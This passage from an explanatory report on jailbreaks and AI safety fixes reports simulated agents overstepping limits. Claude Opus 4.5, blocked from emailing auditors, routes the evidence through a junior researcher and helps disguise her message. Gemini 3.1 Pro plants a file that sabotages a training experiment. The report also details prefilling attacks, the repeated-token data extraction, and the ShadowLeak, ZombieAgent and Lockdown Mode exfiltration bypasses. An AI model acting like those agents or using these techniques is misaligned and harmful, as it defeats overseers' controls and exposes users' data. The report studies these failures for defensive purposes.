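Here p is the probability the safety-trained model gives a token, q is the probability from the version without safety training, and the sum covers every possible token. If the two versions agree completely, D is zero. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer. If safety training raises the probability of refusal from 10% to 99%, D is about 2.2. If safety training only shifts the probabilities from 50% each to 52% and 48% a few words later, D is about 0.0008. In the real models, D was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

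This pattern creates a weakness because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts one multiplied by the probability that it continues. Suppose training cuts the first probability to 0.1% but leaves the second at 90%. The model will then give a harmful answer less than once in 1,000 attempts, but an attacker who can supply the opening words will succeed 90% of the time. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the success rate of this attack rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more words of the harmful answer.

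Normal training methods give a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always begins with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what comes after one.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples. They trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the training answer was an ordinary refusal, and half the time it began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then turned into a refusal. They included ordinary requests too, so that the model would stay useful. The table gives attack success rates on the same 330 questions:

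| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changing the settings that control randomness | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Adding text that software has optimised to cause a harmful answer | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The new examples imitated only the attacks in the first two rows, but the other attacks also became less effective. That is good evidence that the attacks shared a cause and that the training weakened it. Optimised text still worked almost one time in five, so shallow training was probably not the only reason that attack worked.

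Later researchers have looked for better ways to keep models safe beyond the start of an answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to training, because the signals that change a model's weights concentrate on early tokens and leave later ones only partly trained. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that supplying more of a harmful answer still made attacks much more successful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that models often register internally that an answer has become harmful, even far into it, but continue anyway. This internal signal becomes much clearer if, partway through the answer, software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A developer could use the signal to stop the answer without teaching the model anything new about harm.

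Another option is to accept that safety depends on a few early tokens and make those tokens harder to attack. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and record a decision before it replies, and that decision controls the reply. The training changes the model most around the decision rather than around a stock refusal phrase. This removes an easy target, but attackers will presumably try to influence the decision instead.

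Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the early tokens, in their case from fine-tuning. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and six training steps on 100 harmful examples had raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a separate comparison, the rate was 88.9% after normal fine-tuning on harmful examples, but 4.6% with a method that limited how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens. This method protects a company's own fine-tuning service but not a model whose weights are public, because people who download the weights can use any training method they like.

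### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has good reason to change the model's capabilities as well as its refusals. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in a general dataset used midway through training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

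Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had to attack recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and run its own code on the target. It received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results alongside those of two other models:

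| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. One reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Removing material from the later training stages could not take away anything K3 had already learned.

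Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid giving the public a model better at hacking than the best closed ones, not to make the model harmless. It argued that defenders also need these skills to check old code. The policy is coherent, but it is a weak fix for jailbreaks. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in British and American government tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. If the safeguards on K3.1 Pro are no better, users will be able to get help with most of the tasks in Moonshot's test.

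Removing training data should work better for specific facts than for broad skills. A model that has never read a particular laboratory procedure can't reveal it, unless it can work the procedure out from general knowledge or find it with a search tool. But a model that is good at programming can probably work out a lot about hacking even if material on hacking was removed from its training data.

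A more flexible idea is to isolate dangerous knowledge in a separable module. During training, the developer would confine what the model learns from labelled dangerous texts to a designated set of weights, as far as possible. It could then delete those weights from the public version and keep them in a version for approved biologists or security researchers. One training run would serve both groups, whereas with plain data removal the developer would have to train a second model for approved users. Keeping the knowledge in the module is difficult, because some dangerous texts will have no label and the rest of the model may learn enough from harmless texts to fill the gap. Moonshot's modest result suggests that this would be a serious problem for hacking. The developer also has to plan the module before training, so it is not an option for a model already in use.

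### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers can also change the system around the model instead of the model itself, as Anthropic did when it restructured its safeguards in 2025 and OpenAI did when it restricted the links that ChatGPT could open. For agents, the most important design choice is usually which actions to permit. Removing an agent's access to payments, for example, stops it from making payments no matter which attack technique is used, but doesn't prevent any other harmful action.

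One of Lynch and colleagues' simulations shows the strength and limits of this approach. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant on a safety team at Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate how well a new model resisted jailbreaks. It raised the problem with the team and then with the company's leaders, who told it to drop the matter. After the new model launched, Claude tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It also couldn't post in a channel shared with other AI companies.

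The permissions worked, but blocking the agent's email did not change what it was trying to achieve. It turned to a nervous junior researcher who could post in that channel. It gave her the evidence, explained how she could get it out of the company, and helped her word a message to look like an ordinary technical question. It also told her several times that she did not have to act. None of the simulated people had suggested going outside the company. The agent's concern was legitimate, which makes its behaviour harder to judge, but a model with a worse aim could use the same route.

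Designers may also restrict the wrong thing. In the simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment, the project leader had already stopped the agent from posting in a discussion channel, but the agent could still save files in a folder that the training software used. In one run it put a file there that made the experiment do nothing, and the software loaded the file without checking that it was the approved version. Such a check is easy to write and would have blocked this method, but in other runs the agent edited settings or rewrote code. A developer would have to find and close each route or remove the agent's access to the training system.

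### Whether there is a root cause to fix

A sceptic could object that a language model's failures have no root cause to find. Researchers have blamed competing objectives, missing examples, shallow training and science fiction in the training data. Each explanation fits some failures and suggests a different fix. Researchers also cannot determine which explanation is right by finding a faulty line of code, because a language model has none.

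An experiment supports this objection by ruling out one possible cause of the failures, which is that developers' rules about harmful content are often vague. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) replaced those rules with the unambiguous rule that the model must never write the word "purple". They trained three small open models on questions that invited the word, and added other defences. They then attacked the models, mostly by using software to search for a string of text that, when added to a question, would make the model write "purple".

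The table gives the share of attempts in which each defence kept the word out, as a range across the three models. The researchers made the old attacks before they added the defence, so this is a static test. The last column shows an adaptive test, in which they revised the attacks to beat the defence.

| Defence | Ordinary questions | Old attacks | Revised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on examples of attacks | 99.3–100% | 100% | 0–8.7% |
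| Rewording each question before the model reads it | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Showing the model examples of refusals | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Blocking questions that contain unusual text | 100% | 100% | 0–24.2% |

Clear rules were not enough. Training on attacks gave perfect protection against new attacks of the kind used in training but almost none once the attacker adapted, even though it looks like the fix in the table that best addresses the underlying cause.

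Only filtering the output worked reliably in this experiment, because a simple program can check whether a reply contains the word "purple". Few real safeguards can rely on such a simple check. If a model gave a customer a shop's secret discount code in Morse, for example, a filter looking for the code's exact text would miss it. A filter based on a bad definition of unsafe output can also block harmless replies. When Kim and colleagues used a classifier from a well-known safety test to filter answers to harmless reading questions, it rejected 64.3% of them.

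No single repair will stop all jailbreaks. The proposed causes may all stem from models generalising imperfectly from examples, but nobody knows how to remove a cause that broad.

The better reply is that developers can weaken a cause without removing it. Even the failed defences in the Purple Problem made attacks harder to find. For one model, the search software at first needed 100 steps to find a successful string of 20 tokens. After the model had learned to avoid the word, the software needed about 500 steps and at least 100 tokens, and after the model was trained on attacks, it needed 2,300 steps and 300 tokens. The attackers also had full access to the models' weights, which users of a hosted chatbot do not have. On this view, a fix reaches a cause to the extent that it prevents failures the developer did not train on. Both the advice data and Qi and colleagues' partial refusals do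 so to some degree.

Partial fixes help more against accidents than against attackers. If a model misbehaves in 1% of difficult situations instead of 22%, people who use it normally will see far less harm. But an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, and the successful prompt may then work for other people. Making each search 23 times longer matters little if a computer does the searching. Against a determined attacker, a partial fix mainly gives the developer more time to notice the attempts, so the developer still needs filters and account rules.

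### What deeper fixes cost

Finding the cause can take longer than fixing it. Anthropic's three-million-token dataset was small, but the company arrived at it only after testing rival explanations and many versions of its datasets. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5, which had narrower training on near copies, in September, and Opus 4.5, the first released model to benefit from all this work, in November.

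The earlier in training a fix belongs, the more work the developer has to repeat. Documents about the constitution go in before chat training and reinforcement learning, so adding them to a finished model means repeating those stages. Removing data from pretraining would mean starting from the beginning. Safety training that covered last year's model may also leave gaps in the next, because, as Kutasov and colleagues point out, companies are rapidly expanding the tasks on which they train models for capability.

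Some fixes also make the model less useful. Qi and colleagues' deeper training had little effect by their measure. Llama 2's answers beat an older model's 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it. Limiting changes to the first few tokens sometimes did more harm, and lowered one model's score on school mathematics problems after fine-tuning from 41.7% to 37.4%. Moonshot deliberately gave up some hacking ability, which defenders also use to check their own software. Permission limits can remove whole functions. For example, barring an agent from emailing strangers makes it safer but also stops it from answering new customers.

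## Production chatbots that were patched and broken again

Outsiders can rarely trace a failure from the first report through the fix to the next break, because companies often change their products without saying so. Three ChatGPT failures between 2023 and 2026 are exceptions, because enough detail was published to compare the earlier fix with the later one. In each case, OpenAI blocked one route, researchers found another, and OpenAI changed the product again.

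### The repeated-word attack, 2023 to 2024

Nasr and colleagues discovered by accident how to extract training data from ChatGPT. In July 2023, one of them noticed that the model behaved strangely when a prompt repeated a word many times. By the end of the month, they had matched long passages of its output to text on the public internet. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, after a standard 90-day wait. In the strongest version of the attack, over 5% of ChatGPT's output was copied from its training data in runs of at least 50 tokens. One reply contained a real person's email address and phone number.

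Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its own products, had already seen part of the same weakness. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) report in *Bye Bye Bye* that the company's security staff found in April 2023 that repeated characters could make the models ignore instructions and produce nonsense. By October, the staff had traced the effect to repeated tokens. (A common word is usually one token, and a rare word or a phrase is two or more.) They thought the model was making up the strange replies until the November paper suggested that some of the text might be memorised.

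By the time that paper appeared, OpenAI had begun refusing prompts that repeated a single token too often. The filter closely matched the published attack, since the paper had concentrated on single tokens. Dropbox's staff got around it by repeating a sequence of two tokens instead. On January 8, 2024, GPT-3.5 answered such a prompt with passages from the manual of a common programming tool, matching the original for more than 100 tokens. The next day GPT-4 produced part of the Book of Genesis in wording very close to a 2016 English translation, though not every time.

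Neither text was secret, and it is unsurprising that a language model has memorised some of the Bible. But Dropbox could not get that version of the passage by asking GPT-4 to quote the known translations. Like the original attack, the repeated phrase seems to have brought out memorised text that an ordinary request did not.

Dropbox reported its findings on January 24. OpenAI asked for up to 90 days to respond and soon confirmed the vulnerabilities. By January 29, it had widened the filter to cover repeated sequences of more than one token, and a prompt that had worked three weeks earlier now produced a refusal.

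The new filter covered far more prompts than the old one. The models' vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, which allows about 100,000 single-token repeats and 10 billion two-token ones. A program can detect exact repetition without a list of these repeats by shifting a text a few places and checking whether it still matches itself. OpenAI has not made public what its filter checks for. Breitenbach and Wood report no attempt to extract data after January 29, so their account doesn't show whether longer or less regular repeats still worked.

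The filter also did not stop users from asking the model in a few words to repeat something forever, as Nasr and colleagues had done, instead of typing the repeats. Dropbox sent GPT-4 such a request in January and got back more than 10,700 tokens before the connection closed after ten minutes. It reported the problem as a way to waste computing power, not to extract data. OpenAI did not accept that this was a bug, but it added a time limit for long requests.

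None of these changes removed the memorised text. Five days is far too short to retrain GPT-4, and the only change Dropbox saw was that the system now refused certain prompts. Nasr and colleagues had warned in November that such a filter would patch the exploit but leave the vulnerability in place, and Dropbox confirmed this within six weeks. The attack also worked on open models, and a filter on OpenAI's servers doesn't protect people who run those on their own computers.

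### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, 2025 to 2026

In the next case, a chatbot leaks data through the links it opens. If it opens a link with somebody's home address added to the end, the website's owner can read that address in the server's logs. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the chatbot open such a link. The user may not notice, because chatbots often open links in the background to load an image or read a page.

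OpenAI had known about this kind of attack since early 2023. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts how the blog's author reported an image-based version to both OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft responded in May 2023 by generally preventing Bing Chat from loading images. In December, OpenAI added a check meant to allow only safe links. The author later found ways around the check and discovered that OpenAI had left it out of the iPhone and Mac apps.

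In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that spends up to half an hour reading websites and, if the user allows it, private sources such as email. *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on this agent by researchers at Radware, a security company. The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim asks Deep Research to go through the inbox, the agent reads the instructions, finds an employee's name and address in another message, adds them to the attacker's link, and opens it.

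The attack took several attempts to build. The agent recognised the first versions as malicious and refused. Later it sometimes opened the link but left out the personal details. The researchers succeeded by persuading the agent to encode the details first, supposedly for security, so the software that opened the link received what looked like a meaningless string. The agent displayed some of its reasoning at the time, which helped the researchers work out which safeguard was stopping them. The final version worked every time in repeated tests.

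Radware saw no limit on which sites the agent could contact, although OpenAI had been checking image links for a year and a half. In Stone's terms, the earlier fix was not comprehensive, because OpenAI had not applied it everywhere it was needed. The new route was also harder for victims to detect, because the data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer. An employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the data leave.

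Radware reported ShadowLeak on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it resolved on September 3. Radware made the attack public on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

Eight days later, Radware reported a successor in *ZombieAgent*. The report says that OpenAI had responded to the earlier attacks by forbidding ChatGPT to alter links, even if told to. This stopped ShadowLeak, because ChatGPT could no longer add the stolen details to a link. The new attack supplied a set of complete links, each standing for one character. ChatGPT opened them unaltered, as the rule required, but in an order that spelled out the data, and the attacker read the sequence in the server's logs.

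The same researchers got around a second rule just as easily. ChatGPT's memory feature carries facts from one conversation to the next, so an attacker who plants an instruction there can affect every later chat. OpenAI had therefore stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a conversation after it had used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail. Radware used a shared file to plant an instruction in the memory so that whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT would fetch the attacker's email and follow the instructions in it.

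Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on September 30. OpenAI fixed it on December 16, 81 days after the first report. Radware does not describe the fix or report a retest.

*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) probably describes OpenAI's response to ZombieAgent. OpenAI published it on January 28, three weeks after Radware disclosed the attack. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. An agent may open a link automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation and asks whether to open it.

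The announcement does not mention ZombieAgent, so the connection is an inference. The timing is also unclear, because Embrace The Red dates some of the new link checks to around August 2025, before Radware's second report. Radware's new links could hardly have worked in September if the rule had already applied to them, so if both accounts are right, OpenAI may have had the rule for some kinds of links in August and extended it to others by December.

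The crawler rule covers much more than the ban on altering links, which dealt with only one way of putting data into an address. It applies to any address that was not already public, however the attacker or the agent produced it. It blocks a link with a victim's name added, since no crawler will have seen that address, as well as a set of links that an attacker has just made up. OpenAI considered a simpler rule that would allow only well-known sites, but many of those sites forward visitors to other addresses, and an attacker could exploit the forwarding. The simpler rule would also have blocked many harmless sites, and users who see too many warnings start to click through them.

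Embrace The Red points out that an attacker could still leak some data through pages the crawler has already recorded, which OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges. Choosing one page out of 1,000 conveys as much information as three digits, so a few visits could reveal a short code. Embrace The Red had not tested this recently, and suggests slowing such leaks by preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. Some of OpenAI's developers may also not know about the check and may leave it out of a new feature, as happened with the phone app.

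Neither fix stops prompt injection. A hidden instruction in an email can still mislead the agent, and OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through a link's URL. Data can also leak without a link. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) reports that a single malicious prompt could send messages and uploaded files out of the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code.

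### The Lockdown Mode bypass, 2026

OpenAI's broadest measure against such leaks is an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI released it on enterprise plans in February 2026 and, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, extended it to personal accounts on June 4. It limits or turns off live web access, images in replies, Deep Research, connections to services such as email, and several other features. Users lose much of what makes ChatGPT useful as an agent, so OpenAI intends the setting for people who handle sensitive material.

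*The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of data theft from AI agents, explains why this could work. An attacker needs an agent that has access to a secret, reads text from strangers and can act on the outside world. Lockdown Mode mainly takes away the third. OpenAI says the setting is meant to stop the data from leaving, and that it does not keep prompt injections out of what ChatGPT reads.

Willison (2026) liked the design because the limits are ordinary software, so fooling the model isn't enough to get data past a network restriction. He also noted that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT without it does not robustly resist a determined attacker.

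The failure was also in ordinary software. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports findings from the security company Check Point. ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page when a conversation contains the page's code. Since the code may come from a stranger, ChatGPT runs the preview in a sandbox, a restricted area that can't read the user's data or contact other sites without permission.

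*Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) gives a fuller account of Check Point's report. ChatGPT had replaced the browser function that opens new windows with a version that required the user's approval. But the sandbox's settings still permitted popups and allowed them to run outside the sandbox. A malicious page could obtain an unaltered copy of the function and open a window free of all the restrictions, including those of Lockdown Mode.

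The flaw exposed more in some apps than in others. In an older desktop version of ChatGPT, a user only had to talk to a malicious custom chatbot, and it could send their chat history to an attacker. Elsewhere, the victim also had to do something else, such as click on a fake update notice. Duggan found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

OpenAI told Check Point on September 18, 2026 that it had removed both popup permissions from the outer layer of the sandbox. The attack no longer worked when Check Point repeated it, and Check Point published its findings on November 5.

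This was a good repair of the popup flaw. The original protection changed one copy of a function, but a page could find another. The new one withdraws permission to open popups, and the browser enforces this whichever copy a page uses. It should therefore also block ways of opening a popup from the preview besides the one Check Point demonstrated, although nobody has published a test of that.

The preview soon failed in a different way. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes an attack that OpenAI fixed on October 26, more than five weeks after the popup repair. The preview's code could not read the surrounding ChatGPT page directly, but it could reach the page through the feature that draws interactive graphs. When a user opened a shared conversation containing the attack, the attacker's code ran with that user's account access and could read their private conversations.

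Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were separate vulnerabilities in the same component, so the October attack is not evidence that the September fix failed. It does suggest that the preview is a risky feature in a product that holds private conversations. OpenAI fixed the two known ways out of the sandbox, but ChatGPT still runs strangers' code inside a signed-in account. More generally, Duggan says every new feature can open a path that a setting like Lockdown Mode then has to cover.

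### How far the later fixes reached

| | Repeated words | Data in web links | Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier protection | Refuse prompts that repeat a single token | Forbid ChatGPT to alter links | Limit or turn off features that contact the outside world |
| What got around it | A repeated sequence of two tokens | Links prepared in advance | A popup from the page preview |
| Later fix | Refuse longer repeated sequences too | Probably, open only public links automatically | Remove the preview's permission to open popups |
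| Date of later fix | By January 29, 2024 | December 16, 2025 | September 18, 2026 |
| Reach of later fix | The technique, at least in its exact form | Most leaks through web addresses | Probably all popups from the preview |
| What remained | Memorised training data | Prompt injection, and other routes out | Prompt injection, and strangers' code in the preview |

OpenAI's earlier protections against repeated words and altered links covered only the attacker's specific actions, such as repeating one token or changing an address, and the next attacker got the same result by doing something slightly different. Its later rule for links was better because it targeted the result, private data reaching a stranger's website. Lockdown Mode targeted the result from the start, but it failed because OpenAI had overlooked one of the ways the data could get out.

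*The Framing Gap* reports how attack success varied with the wording of instructions that told an agent to keep data confidential. A broad instruction not to reveal the data in any form cut the success rate from 31.9% to zero. When the instruction listed particular forbidden behaviours and left out the general clause, 48.8% of attacks succeeded. The researchers call the broad version brittle because its effect depended on the exact phrase. It also works only as long as the model obeys it, whereas OpenAI's rule for links runs outside the model.

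None of the later fixes repaired the model. That may have been right for the links and the popups, because a program that refuses to open an unknown address works even when an attacker has fooled the model. For the repeated words, a filter was more of a stopgap. Training the next model on data with fewer duplicates and less personal information would have been a deeper fix, and OpenAI could have done that while the filter ran. Dropbox's tests could not have shown whether OpenAI did so.

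OpenAI widened the repetition filter within five days of Dropbox's report but took 81 days to address ZombieAgent. A rule that depends on a crawler's record of the web is presumably much harder to build than a wider text filter. But part of the delay may have been unrelated to engineering, since Bugcrowd was still following up with OpenAI about the report on October 28. OpenAI could have switched off the agent's access to unfamiliar links in the meantime, which would have made the agent somewhat less useful. Radware mentions no such temporary measure in its account.

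### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases are public only because somebody got past a protection, so they can't show that fixes to chatbots usually fail. When a fix holds, a researcher who tries to beat it has nothing dramatic to publish, and the company has little reason to write about an attack that no longer works.

Suppose a company makes 200 fixes in a year and the public learns of three that failed. Researchers may have tested all 200 and found only those three failures, a failure rate of 1.5%, or they may have tested only four. The news coverage would look the same in both cases, and we could only tell them apart by knowing how many fixes people had tried to break.

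Some failed fixes also go unreported. A criminal who finds a way around a fix will keep quiet about it, a company may repair a broken fix before any researcher notices, and researchers often agree to delay publication. The public cases therefore omit an unknown number of both failures and successes. The unreported successes probably far outnumber the unreported failures, given how many small changes a company makes to its filters, but this is a guess.

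Who publishes also affects which cases become known. Radware and Check Point sell security products, and Radware ends its account of ZombieAgent by inviting readers to try its protection for AI agents. This gives researchers a reason to choose famous products and alarming attacks, though it does not make their findings wrong, since OpenAI changed its product in response to both companies' reports. ChatGPT was an obvious target, with more than 800 million weekly users when Radware wrote. That all three cases concern OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that its fixes are worse than its competitors'.

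Production chatbots do sometimes resist attacks in testing. In August 2026, *The Framing Gap* reported that ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials of hidden instructions, while a model accessed directly through the API leaked in up to 100% of trials under some conditions. The difference suggests that something in the product was stopping the attacks. The researchers could not inspect the product, so they did not say whether the link rule, a classifier or something else was responsible. Zero leaks in 48 trials also doesn't rule out a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

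To measure a real failure rate, someone would have to list a company's fixes before knowing how they turned out, choose some at random, and have testers spend equal effort trying to get around each one. OpenAI could do this with its own records, but outside researchers can't because no complete list of the fixes is public.

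## Testing from outside which kind of fix was applied

Outsiders can't measure how often a company's fixes fail, but they can test a single fix. A tester attacks the product before and after the change, using some attacks similar to the reported jailbreak and some less similar, and compares how often each kind succeeds. This measures how broadly the fix works, but it gives much weaker evidence of which part of the system the developer changed.

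The tester should have the developer's permission. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the terms of nine companies that sell access to models and found that six either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. A company may also mistake the tests for a real attack and close the tester's account. Both problems are less likely if the tester works through the company's official programme.

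### Four sets of attacks and one of harmless requests

The tester prepares four sets of attacks while the jailbreak still works:

1. The reported case: the original prompt, sent many times.
2. Rewordings: the same trick and the same forbidden request in other words.
3. Other topics: the same trick with different forbidden requests.
4. Other techniques: different tricks that seem to exploit the same weakness.

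For the online shop's bot, the first set contains the request for a poem that spells out the discount code, and the second contains other ways of asking for the same kind of poem. The third contains requests for poems that give away other secrets, such as what the shop pays its suppliers. The fourth contains requests for the discount code in Morse or as the answer to a riddle.

The fourth set depends on a diagnosis that may be wrong. If its attacks work for a different reason than the reported jailbreak does, a good fix won't stop them and will look narrower than it is. A tester with two plausible diagnoses should write a set for each and report the results separately.

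A fifth set contains harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as one for a poem about the summer sale. If the bot starts refusing these, the shop may have stopped the attack by blocking poems in general.

The tester runs all five sets before the fix, preferably twice, because results vary even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses repeat runs of an unchanged model to measure how much apparent change is noise. The noise can be large. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack more than once against a model with no safeguards. The runs succeeded on overlapping but different requests, with a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean exactly the same requests.

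After the fix, the tester repeats every test with the same prompts, settings and number of attempts, and adds some new prompts. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, similarly recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from it. The permanent set lets testers compare versions, and the fresh set shows whether the improvement extends to unused prompts.

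Ideally, the tester collects the first results before reporting the jailbreak, because the developer may block it within hours. If the jailbreak is dangerous, though, waiting several days to build a careful test would be wrong. The tester could instead run a small version of the test in an afternoon, or report at once and ask the developer to run the sets on the old system.

The tester should also keep some prompts from the last three attack sets private until after the retest, so that the developer can't train on them. The tester should then give the developer all of them.

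The method for judging answers must also stay the same, and it must be accurate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open models. One method succeeded 96.0% of the time under a phrase check, which counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of 50 replies had only translated the request back into English. Similarly, if a retrained model gives vague answers instead of refusing, the phrase check will count them as successful attacks, and the fix will look useless.

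### Calculating the relative reduction

For each set of attacks, the tester calculates how much of the original success rate the fix removed:

relative reduction = 1 − (success rate after ÷ success rate before)

If 70 of 100 attempts worked before the fix and 7 work afterwards, the relative reduction is 1 − (7 ÷ 70), or 90%. The table gives invented results for three fixes the shop might try, with 100 attempts per set and the relative reduction in brackets.

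| Set | Before | Narrow fix | Broad fix | Crude fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported case | 80 | 0 (100%) | 4 (95%) | 0 (100%) |
| Rewordings | 70 | 35 (50%) | 7 (90%) | 0 (100%) |
| Same technique, other topics | 60 | 54 (10%) | 9 (85%) | 3 (95%) |
| Other techniques | 50 | 50 (0%) | 10 (80%) | 5 (90%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 2 | 3 | 4 | 65 |

The narrow fix beats the broad one on the reported case, so anyone who tried only that prompt would choose the wrong fix. The narrow fix's effect halves when the wording changes and is gone by the fourth set, as expected from a signature-style patch. The broad fix lets a few of the original attacks through but works almost as well on unreported techniques. The crude fix looks best overall in the earlier rows, but in the last row it refuses 65 of 100 innocent customers.

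Averaging the four sets would hide these profiles. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) gives a real example of uneven protection. Its guard for AI agents was tested against attackers who had adapted to it. The guard cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 53.3% to 43.3%, a relative reduction of 19%. For another family, which targeted private data, the rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3%, a relative reduction of 81%.

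The formula can't be used if no attack succeeded before the fix. It also gives 80% both for a drop from 50% to 10% and for one from 0.5% to 0.1%, so the tester should always publish the original rates.

Success rates can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the bot refuses 10 of 200 harmless requests before an update and 10 different ones afterwards. The refusal rate is still 5%, but 20 customers would notice a difference. *RADE* proposes a statistic that detects this:

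D = the probability that the old and new versions respond to the same request with different types of outcome

The types of outcome might be answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. In this example D is 20 out of 200, or 10%. A high value isn't necessarily bad, but it shows which requests to look at. D doesn't measure changes in what an answer contains. Chance also raises D, since a request that the bot refuses half the time will get a different outcome in half of all pairs of runs, even without an update.

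### How much 100 attempts can show

The narrow fix stopped all 100 attempts at the reported case, but its true failure rate may not be zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no successful jailbreaks in 100 independent attempts would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a true rate of nearly 3% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit. To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a successful jailbreak.

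This matters most when the jailbreak was unreliable before the fix. If 80% of attempts worked before and none of 100 work now, the fix has clearly cut the success rate by a lot. If only 5% worked before, the formula still gives a 100% reduction for the same result, but the true rate might have fallen only from 5% to 3%.

Small differences are also uncertain. With 100 attempts before and 100 after, the narrow fix's drop from 60 to 54 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the fix may have done nothing for other topics. The broad fix's drop from 50 to 10 has a margin of about 11 points and is much too large to be due to chance.

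These calculations assume that each attempt provides new information. Ten rewordings tried ten times each also make 100 attempts, but they give only ten pieces of evidence about whether the fix works on new wording. Trying 100 different prompts once each is better, except when testing the reported case.

### Repeated tries

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

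1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% leak and 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The shop's broad fix left other techniques with a 10% success rate, so an attacker would have a 90% chance of getting the code within 22 tries. The fix still makes the attack harder, because it raises the average number of tries needed from two to ten. In general, an 80% relative reduction in the success rate multiplies that average by five.

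Nguyen and colleagues show that a single try can be misleading. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, without any jailbreak, and their language-model judge flagged no answers as harmful. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A rough check by hand put the figure at 42%.

Real tries are often not independent, however. Suppose one of 100 requests always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but repeating the same 100 requests will never unlock a second one. If each request worked 1% of the time, 100 tries at each would unlock about 63 of them. A tester can't distinguish these cases from one round of testing, so they have to repeat individual requests.

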